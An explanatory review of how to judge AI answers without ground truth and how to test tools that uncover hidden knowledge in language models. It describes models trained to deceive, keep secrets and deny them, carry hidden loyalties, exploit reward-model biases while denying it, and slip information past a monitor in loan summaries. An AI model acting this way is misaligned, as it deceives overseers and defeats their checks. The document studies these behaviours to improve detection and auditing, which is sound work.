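Medical researchers needed a way to estimate accuracy without ground truth because they often have to assess a new test for a disease by comparing it with an older test that also makes mistakes. Survey researchers have a similar problem when someone answers a question differently in two interviews. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of individual observers of patients without knowing the correct observations. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980), Hui and Walter did the same for two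 imperfect tests used in two populations with different rates of the disease.

Both methods assume that judges err independently given the truth. This means that if we know the right answer to a question, learning that one judge got it wrong doesn't make it more likely that another judge did. The truth is then the only thing connecting the judges' answers, so any agreement beyond chance must come from it.

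### Three judges and a yes-or-no question

Suppose three judges answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is equally likely to be wrong whether the truth is "yes" or "no". Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be their accuracies. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which rearranges to

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who is always right.

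Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only judge 1:

(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for 2p₂ − 1 and 0.4 for 2p₃ − 1, so judge 2 is right 80% of the time and judge 3 is right 70% of the time.

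The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. On yes-or-no questions, judges with those accuracies would agree exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, so we have to assume that the judges do better than guessing.

A real test's rate of missed cases often differs from its rate of false alarms, so Hui and Walter give each test two error rates. With two tests and two populations, there are six unknowns to estimate, namely four error rates and two rates of disease. Each population provides three independent numbers, because people fall into four groups (positive on both tests, negative on both, positive on only the first, or positive on only the second) whose shares must add up to 1. The two populations together therefore provide six numbers, as many as there are unknowns.

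Dawid and Skene's method works for any number of judges and possible answers. It uses the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which goes as follows:

1. Guess how accurate each judge is.
2. Use these accuracies to calculate how probable each answer to each question is, given what the judges said.
3. Re-estimate each judge's accuracy as the average probability of the answers that judge gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

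For example, suppose that judges 1, 2 and 3 have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. If judge 1 says "yes" and the other two say "no", the odds of "yes" to "no" are 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.054 to 0.056, so the best judge's answer almost balances the other two.

### Three judges who follow human belief

Now suppose that the judges track what humans believe rather than tracking the truth directly. They match human belief 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and humans are right 60% of the time. Each judge departs from human belief independently of the other judges and of whether humans are right.

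The judges still agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions, because the same formula applies with human belief in place of the truth. The method therefore still reports that judge 1 is right 90% of the time. Judge 1 is actually right when humans are right and the judge matches them, or when humans are wrong and the judge doesn't:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The true accuracies of the other two are 0.56 and 0.54. Asking more questions won't reveal the problem, because three independent judges could produce exactly the same agreement rates.

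Adding an honest judge doesn't help either. Suppose a direct translator that is always right joins the panel. It matches human belief 60% of the time, so the method estimates its accuracy as 0.6, the lowest of the four. The best way to combine independent judges is to weight each vote by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy. Using the estimated accuracies, the direct translator would get a weight of 0.41, compared with 2.20 for judge 1.

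### Estimating the reliability of a pool of models

In October 2026, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, adapted Dawid and Skene's method to language models. They assume that each model has a single reliability π, and that when it is wrong it is equally likely to choose any of the other options. With K options, a model's vote gets the weight

w = log(π(K − 1) / (1 − π))

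A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer.

The researchers also prove that the answers alone determine the reliabilities, a property called identifiability, under four conditions. The questions must have at least three options, at least three models must have a reliability different from 1/K, the models must err independently given the truth, and each model's reliability must be the same for every question. Unlike in the yes-or-no case, the models don't have to be better than guessing.

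An example shows why a third option helps. If three models always answer three-option questions wrong, choosing at random between the two wrong answers, each pair agrees half the time. Each pair also agrees half the time if the models are each right two thirds of the time. But all three agree 25% of the time in the first case and about 31% in the second, so the three-way agreement rate distinguishes the two cases. The proof compares pairs and triples in a similar way. With only two options, reversing every model's answers changes neither the pairwise nor the three-way agreement rate.

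The vault question could have three options, such as "on the pedestal", "elsewhere in the vault" and "outside", but the proof would still not apply to a good fake screen. Judges who watched the footage would all choose "on the pedestal", so their errors would not be independent.

Rozza and colleagues tested the method on 1,560 questions about general knowledge, science, common sense and school maths, with nine models of up to 3 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled eight answers from each model and used the share of samples that gave each answer. Plain majority voting used one answer per model.

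| Method | Uses labelled questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | 63.0% |
| All models' sampled answers, weighted equally | No | 71.4% |
| Best single model | To choose the model | 75.0% |
| Weights from measured accuracy | Yes | 76.2% |
| Weights from agreement | No | 76.9% |

The weights from agreement did about as well as weights that needed an answer key. On questions where at least one model had the right answer but that answer wasn't the clear favourite, the weights from agreement raised accuracy from 6.2% under majority voting to 55.5%. Most of the gain over the best single model came from the maths questions, where that model was relatively weak.

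When each model gave only one answer per question, the algorithm had a second possible solution that gave the strongest models very low reliabilities. Only about 9% of its verdicts were right, yet it fitted the data better than the solution the researchers used. The researchers avoided this solution because of where their algorithm happened to start. The method was also very overconfident, since its average confidence was 99.1% but only 76.9% of its verdicts were right.

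Rozza and colleagues also tested two earlier label-free methods. Both ranked the models almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97 with true accuracy) but overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 0.14 for one method and 0.10 for the other. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, because these methods treat agreement on a wrong answer as evidence that it is right. A correct ranking may be enough for choosing between models, but a judge deciding whether to trust an answer needs the actual accuracy.

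### Paying for answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction uses agreement to reward honest answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 to encourage honest feedback when nobody could check it. It pays people according to how much their answers help predict other people's answers.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the method to language models. Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant (the target) was to give its answer, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. The participant whose answer the expert sees is the source, and its score is

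log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Every participant takes a turn as source and as target, and the scores are combined. The expert doesn't need the right answer. It gets three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how one participant's answers relate to the other's.

The three judges from earlier show how the reward works. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common, so the expert gives each of judge 2's possible answers a probability of 0.5 before seeing judge 1's answer. After seeing it, the expert assigns a probability of 0.74 to judge 2 giving the same answer. Using natural logarithms, judge 1 earns log(0.74/0.5) = 0.39 when the answers match and log(0.26/0.5) = −0.65 when they don't, an average of 0.12. If judge 1 answered at random and the expert knew it, the average would be 0. If judge 1 reversed every answer while the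 expert still expected honesty, the average would be −0.38.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, if all the participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, honest answering is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward on average. A second theorem shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when prior beliefs differ, but not too widely, provided that there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same population.

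But another equilibrium can have the same payoff. If every judge reversed every answer and the expert knew it, judge 1 would still earn 0.12, because the reversed answers are just as informative. Also, the theorems are about whether participants report their own answers truthfully, and a truthfully reported answer can still be wrong.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then used peer prediction to try to restore its accuracy, with a 135-million-parameter model as the expert. Further training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to mark the answers directly. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

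The researchers also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest participants from ones told to give false but convincing answers. Direct marking did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge. Peer prediction usually worked better as the size gap grew, and still worked when participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. The researchers suggest that an expert able to solve a problem needs little help from the source's answer, while a weak expert relies on it heavily, so a false answer makes the weak expert's prediction worse by a larger amount.

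The results varied widely between models and subjects. With 7-billion-parameter Qwen participants, the honest copy outscored the deceptive copy on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, but on only 44% when it had 3 billion. The correlation between scores and true accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

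The mix of participants matters too. In a group of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured honesty when one participant was deceptive, but favoured deception when two or three were. Results were better with a much smaller expert, though mixed when three participants were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems don't cover collusion.

Participants who all follow human belief could produce the same effect without colluding. Suppose a system knows both where the diamond is and what humans believe, and judge 2 matches human belief 80% of the time. If the system reports the truth, it matches judge 2 on 56% of questions and earns an average of 0.007. If it reports human belief, it matches judge 2 on 80% and earns 0.19. The theorems don't rule this out, because they don't compare honest answers with answers that depend on other things the system knows, such as what humans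 believe.

Longer answers could reduce this incentive. A direct translator could report that the diamond is gone and that a screen makes the pedestal look normal. The expert could then predict that the other participants will say the diamond is safe, so the true answer would earn a good score. Qiu and colleagues similarly observe that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. But a human simulator that only says the diamond is safe would help the expert at least as much, so the score still would not favor the truth.

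### How far the errors of different models are correlated

Studies from 2025 and 2026 consistently find that different language models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

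The effect can be stronger in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

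Researchers often express this dependence as the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs, asking whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two replies was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models to check labels for online shopping data.

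| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 5 small open models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 6 leading models and 5 small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| SynthAVE: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

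Adding more judges of the same kind has little effect. As the number of judges n grows, the effective number of independent judges n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of ρ = 0.39, even a very large panel is equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

Kohli estimated that a panel of nine models would have been about 94% accurate if the models had made errors independently. The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy estimated for independent errors.

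Rozza and colleagues obtained a large improvement, but their models ranged from 24% to 75% accurate, so there was much to gain from working out which ones to trust. Kohli's models were all between 64% and 72% accurate, which left little for the weights to correct. The SynthAVE panel did outperform each of its members, so a panel can still be useful when its members' errors are correlated.

The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were each 91% to 93% accurate, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers don't know why. On the main set of questions, correcting for how difficult the questions were for the smaller models hardly changed the correlation between the leading models.

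*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. Two forecasters who each give an event a 30% chance will both be too low if it happens, even if they reasoned separately.

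In the example of three judges who follow human belief, the average correlation between their errors is about 0.34, well within the range these studies found. The judges in the studies were mostly much more accurate than 58%, so the comparison doesn't suggest that real panels are as misleading as the one in the example. But correlations of this size can make the estimates badly wrong.

The studies may also miss the errors that matter most for hidden variables, which are the mistakes models share with most people. Kohli's answer key was the majority opinion of 100 human annotators, so on the 51 sentence pairs that all nine models got wrong, the models made a mistake that most annotators didn't. If they had shared a mistake with most annotators, their answers would have matched the key and counted as correct. Models trained on human text have many opportunities to learn such mistakes, so a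 panel of them could agree on one even if different companies had built them.

### Evidence from outside the panel

Researchers can try to model how judges' votes depend on one another instead of assuming independence, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does. Rozza and colleagues tried adding a tempting wrong answer that several models might choose at once, but this lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. In the three-judge example, no such model can use votes alone to tell judges who track the truth from judges who track human belief, because both produce identical patterns of answers.

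A more varied panel can help with mistakes that only some of the judges make. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, errors by leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, which is why the mixed panel was equivalent to the largest number of independent judges. But on the main set of questions, the majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was right more often (93.3%) than that of the mixed panel (91.5%). The small models had also learned from human text, so adding them would not correct a mistaken belief that nearly everyone holds.

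Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. This works if the trusted examples include the kind of question where the judges share a mistake. For hidden variables, people can usually label only the questions they can check, and a human simulator answers those correctly.

People may know how often something happens without knowing in which cases it happened. Suppose a company runs 1,000 vaults, and police recover 300 diamonds stolen from them in one year but can't tell which vault each came from. If the panel's estimates imply only 20 thefts that year, the company knows the judges missed most of the thefts, even if they agreed on every vault. It still wouldn't know which answers were wrong.

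## Building tests in which the answer is known

Before relying on a method of judging, researchers need to try it on questions whose answers they know. They therefore build cases in which somebody knows the answer and the judge doesn't. Most of these tests follow one of four designs:

| Design | Who knows the answer | Who doesn't | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld expertise | Experts, or whoever wrote the answer key | The non-experts supervising the model | Laypeople's difficulty with an expert subject resembles everyone's difficulty with uncheckable questions |
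| Planted rule | The researchers | A judge who sees only the model's answers | The model still works out the right answer when it gives a wrong one |
| Tampered measurements | The researchers | A detector that sees mostly measurements | Written examples of tampering resemble what a capable planner would do |
| Planted secret or goal | The researchers who trained the model | The auditor, meaning the person or program investigating it | A model trained to hide something resembles one that came to hide it in some other way |

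### Experts who mark the results

In a 2021 post, Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote ARC's original report, suggested "sandwiching", which tests supervision on a model whose knowledge falls between that of two groups of people. For example, a language model might know more medicine than most people but less than doctors. Laypeople use the method under test to try to get good medical advice from the model without help from doctors, and doctors then mark the results.

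Bowman and colleagues ran an early trial of the idea in 2022, in which people worked with a language model and published answer keys took the place of the experts. The debate experiments created a similar gap by hiding a story from the judges, rather than by using judges who lacked expertise.

Sandwiching has the advantage of testing real people on real subjects, but it needs an expert, and nobody is an expert on what a model's activations mean. To test answers about a model's workings, researchers have to put something in the model themselves, so that they know the correct answer.

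### Planted rules and tampered measurements

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". They did this for 12 sets of questions, including addition problems. A model that answers as Bob would is a simple version of a human simulator, and the researchers know both Bob's answer and the right one.

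They trained probes on activations from prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. They measured success by the share of the gap in AUC that a probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe with Bob − model with Bob) / (model with Alice − model with Bob)

The best probing method, which used labelled pairs of opposite answers, recovered on average 89% of the gap in AUC between the model's answers on Alice's prompts and on Bob's. If those AUCs were 0.95 and 0.35, for example, a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would score 0.884 on Bob's prompts. The share recovered fell to 75% when the test questions were harder than those used to train the probe.

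Anyone who can add could get the right sums by reading the prompt. A linear probe's success is still informative because the probe is too simple to do the addition itself, so the model being studied must have done most of it. A language model that reads activations could do the addition itself, which makes its successes harder to interpret.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) came closer to the SmartVault, with four sets of text cases, one of them based on a diamond in a vault. Each case comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When all the measurements are positive, either the outcome occurred or something tampered with the measurements, and a detector has to tell which. It can use the activations of a model that predicts the measurements well, along with some easy cases that have reliable labels. The paper's detectors beat simple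 baselines on most of the four sets but left considerable room for improvement.

This test is fairly demanding because a detector that merely predicts the measurements fails it, as a human simulator would. But it doesn't require the detector to explain anything. Researchers can plant a secret in a model to test whether a method uncovers it.

### Models trained to keep a secret

In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds of secret-keeping model. The first kind plays Taboo, giving hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever saying it. There are 20 of these models, each with a different word that doesn't appear in its training data. The second kind answers as if the user were male or female but denies knowing the user's gender. The third follows instructions encoded in its prompt as a string of letters and digits, and never reveals them.

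In the Taboo and gender models, the secret comes from training, so it isn't in the prompt. The encoded instructions are in the prompt, but a reader has to decode them.

Other models have hidden habits or goals. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked directly. An automated investigator tried to identify them with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation. These helped more than tools that read activations, even though the models had been trained to conceal their behaviours.

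Models that learned the planted behaviour from made-up documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples of the behaviour, and training models more thoroughly not to confess made auditing harder. A method's success rate on such a benchmark therefore depends partly on how the benchmark's creators trained the models.

### Activation oracles

Unlike natural language autoencoders, activation oracles, one of the tools in the CHIVE study, let an auditor ask a specific question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built oracles for four models. Each oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it reads.

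The auditor runs the target model on a text and records some of its activations. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each of them, followed by a question such as "What is the secret word?" Early in the oracle's computation, the researchers change its own activation h at each placeholder to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where v is the target's activation. Dividing by ‖v‖ and multiplying by ‖h‖ keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h, so the oracle receives inputs of the size it is used to.

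The oracles were trained on about a million examples. In about 60% of them, the oracle had to produce words that came just before or after the recorded activations. Others were questions about the instructions a model had received, or yes-or-no questions about a text. All the activations came from the original models, so the oracles were not exposed to a model with a planted secret before the tests.

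The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time on the Taboo models, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read a model's internals. It scored 59% on the encoded instructions, compared with 52%. Methods that didn't look inside the models did better against the oracle. The best one had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is", and it beat the oracle on one of the three tasks.

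Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little evidence. The researchers also caution that each test model differs from the original in only a few ways, whereas ordinary training changes a model in many ways.

An oracle trained on top of the secret-keeping model itself can do worse. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that such an oracle rarely recovers that model's hidden word. This may be because the oracle inherits the model's training not to say it.

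### What a reader of the text can do

Suppose an oracle reads the activations of a model processing the words "United States" and correctly answers that the country's currency is the dollar. This is no evidence that the oracle found the currency in the activations, because it could have worked out which words the model was processing and answered from its own knowledge.

To test for this, researchers give the same text and question to a comparable model without the activations. If it does as well, the oracle's score provides no evidence of access to a hidden variable. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this text-only control on six types of factual question that earlier researchers had used to test such methods. LIT, a trained method like an activation oracle, received the activations for every word. Patchscopes,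 which needs no training, received one. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from Llama's activations. An ordinary Llama given only these reconstructions averaged 64%, the same as LIT, so the activations contained enough of the text to explain LIT's score. Answering from text recovered this way is a shortcut called text inversion. Activation oracles are heavily trained for it, since most of their training tasks are to predict nearby words.

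Li and colleagues then trained target models on facts about invented people to separate the target's knowledge from the reader's. When a person's favourite food or country fitted the associations of their name, LIT did fairly well, naming the right country 72% of the time. Accuracy on countries fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to 0% when both the people and the facts were pure fantasy. The researchers also taught the fantasy facts to the reader but not to the target. LIT then gave the "correct" favourite food 45% of the time, reporting its own knowledge as the target's.

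Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with invented people. Their oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. So an oracle can recover some facts that exist only in the target's weights, though not reliably.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the released oracles on tasks related to safety. In one test, a model worked on problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. For example, one version of a problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, while the other gave only its area. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that fitted the model's working in both versions. The words were the same but the model's situation differed, so an oracle that used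 the activations should often have given different answers. The oracle tested gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

The researchers also found a case where the oracle's training produced misleading successes. Qwen models either refuse to discuss or lie about some subjects that are politically sensitive in China, so they asked an oracle what the model was hiding. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation did about as well as the oracle on most prompts. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because training it to answer questions had weakened its own censorship. A test of an oracle therefore needs both a text-only control and a control without activations.

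The oracles did have some successes that text couldn't explain. When the researchers pushed a model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before a reader could see any difference in the model's writing. Oracles have also improved since. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained them on questions that were hard to answer from the preceding text but might be easier with the activations.

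In one test by Bauer and colleagues, an oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score beat that of the same base model reading the full text, but the base model hadn't received the oracle's training. In an early run, they gave another model the same training as an oracle, with the full text in place of activations, and it performed similarly. They don't consider this strong evidence, but it is the fairer comparison because the two models differ only in what they receive.

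Planted secrets allow a cleaner control because several models can process the same text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on 12 models made from four base models, with each model concealing "moon", "ship" or "snow". The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. Someone guessing from the text alone would have to give the same answer for all three versions of a base model, but the descriptions gave three different answers, which must have come from the activations.

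This is good evidence that the tools can read something besides text, but only for secrets put in by fine-tuning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that, by its definitions, such secrets are the only case where a monitor reading activations can outperform one reading the transcript. CHIVE's comparison on ordinary behaviour found no advantage over reading the conversation.

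The result of a text-only control also depends on which model reads the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. By that comparison alone, the descriptions seemed to reveal information that the model had but couldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone.

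The comparison with Qwen tests whether the descriptions contain something the model can't report, and the comparison with Claude tests whether an auditor needs them. An auditor with a better reader than the model under investigation could skip the autoencoder on these tasks, but one investigating the most capable model available might not have a better reader.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that during the first 100 rounds of training, descriptions became better at conveying a book's period and the methods a model used on maths problems. The descriptions then got worse at both, even as the reconstruction score kept improving. The researchers could see this only because they had tests with known answers.

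### How much confidence to place in an oracle

If an oracle names the right word 21% of the time, an auditor needs a way to recognise the right answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five measures of confidence on oracles for four Qwen and Gemma models. The tests used the Taboo task and combined 20 secret words, 100 messages to the target and three questions to the oracle, for 6,000 samples per method and oracle.

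- **Answer probability:** the probability the oracle gives to the word it writes.
- **Agreement:** how often the most common answer appears when the oracle answers 20 times with some randomness.
- **Stated number:** the oracle's reply when asked how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100.
- **Label score:** the probability the oracle gives to the label "very high" when asked how confident it is.
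- **Forced choice:** the probability of the best candidate when the oracle has to choose from the 20 words.

A good confidence score should match how often the answers are right. To measure this, the researchers sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If an oracle always claimed 90% confidence but was right 60% of the time, its ECE would be 0.30. The AUC here measures how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Each range below covers the four oracles:

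| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Stated number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Label score | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless. The Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the larger Qwen oracle gave higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong. The same question produced a useful signal when the researchers looked at the probabilities of the labels instead of the written reply.

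Forced choice works so well partly because the oracles' wrong answers in free text tended to be generic words like "secret" or "password", and were rarely other secret words. When the oracles had to choose from the 20 candidates, they picked the right word in a third to a half of those cases.

Torrielli and colleagues didn't run the test without activations, but its design makes that text-only control unnecessary. Without activations, the oracle would get the same input for all 20 secret words, so it couldn't be right more than 5% of the time. Every method scored well above that.

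An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of 20 candidates, so agreement among repeated answers is the most reliable measure. Five secret words with known answers are enough to tune the level of randomness it uses. Bauer and colleagues used a similar method with ten answers. Their oracle was right 46.6% of the time overall, but 94.3% when at least eight of the ten answers agreed. Only 19.4% of cases met that threshold, so an auditor using it would have to discard most of the answers.

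Even setting up the oracle can require knowing the answers. On the larger Qwen model, accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the network and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through. For three of the four oracles, the researchers chose the depth that gave the highest accuracy on the task. The best depth ranged from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the network, and an auditor who didn't know the secret couldn't measure accuracy to choose it.

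### Split Personality Training

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) added a reviewer to the model itself instead of training a separate oracle. The reviewer is a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers a user. The researchers then switch them on, insert a prompt for an honest review, and get a short explanation ending in "pass" or "fail". The user never sees the review, and the extra weights can't affect the original answer.

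To produce the training data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged some kind of misbehaviour, such as flattery. The model being trained answered under both. Claude saw which instructions had produced each answer, information that an outside reader wouldn't have. It wrote a review as if it were the model and discarded examples where the misbehaviour was too obvious.

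The main test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a planted goal. It had learned to exploit made-up biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding countries' populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. Half of the answers under review showed one of these biases:

| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the extra weights | 0% | 100% | 50% |
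| An ordinary Llama reading the text | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The 96% in the paper's headline is therefore an average of two rates, and a model that always said "pass" would score 50%. The text-only control leaves a gap of about 24 points. But the ordinary Llama had no training in writing reviews, so the gap combines the effects of that training with those of the model's inside knowledge.

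Other evidence also makes guessing an unlikely explanation for the result. The reviews often named the made-up biases, which no outside reader could have known. When the researchers activated the reviewer in an empty conversation, it sometimes listed habits from its training, such as asking for tips in German. The reviewer had no answer to read, so this knowledge must have come from the model's weights.

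The reviewer may not have reported what the model was computing when it wrote a particular answer, because a reviewer that knows the list of biases can find one by rereading the answer. In the most accurate version, the extra weights were also active while the model reread its answer, which slightly changed its activations. When the researchers kept those activations unchanged, average accuracy fell to between 84.8% and 87.3%.

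Dietz and colleagues accept that a reviewer trained on another model's reviews will learn some shortcuts, including predicting what that model would write. This is the evaluation simulator again, with Claude as the evaluator. They estimated the shortcuts' effect with Gemma, a smaller model, by swapping the instructions so that they no longer matched the answers under review. A Gemma reviewer trained and tested on Gemma's own answers lost 9.2 percentage points of accuracy. One trained and tested on Qwen's answers, whose reasoning it couldn't have remembered, lost 4.5 points. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning, which would make that knowledge about as important as the shortcuts. They call the estimate approximate. It assumes that swapping the instructions weakens the shortcuts equally in both reviewers, although the two learned from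 different data. Nobody has repeated the calculation on the Llama model that produced the 96%.

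## Why a constructed reference standard may measure the wrong thing

In a planted-answer test, researchers know what they trained the model to do, but not what it learned. A model trained to keep the user's gender secret may believe that the user is a woman and hide this, or it may only have learned to respond with a denial whenever someone mentions gender. The model is lying only in the first case, but the transcript looks the same in both.

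### Three ways to mislabel a lie

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody can yet evaluate a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label deceptive or honest. Each label is a claim about what the model believes and wants, and Smith and colleagues think the field lacks examples where such claims are secure.

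A conditioned response can be mistaken for a strategy. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, is acting on a view of what the opponent will believe. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions based on the summaries. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got the information past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about certain nationalities. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow,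 but they say it would take further experiments to tell. For the dog, an experiment could check whether it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it.

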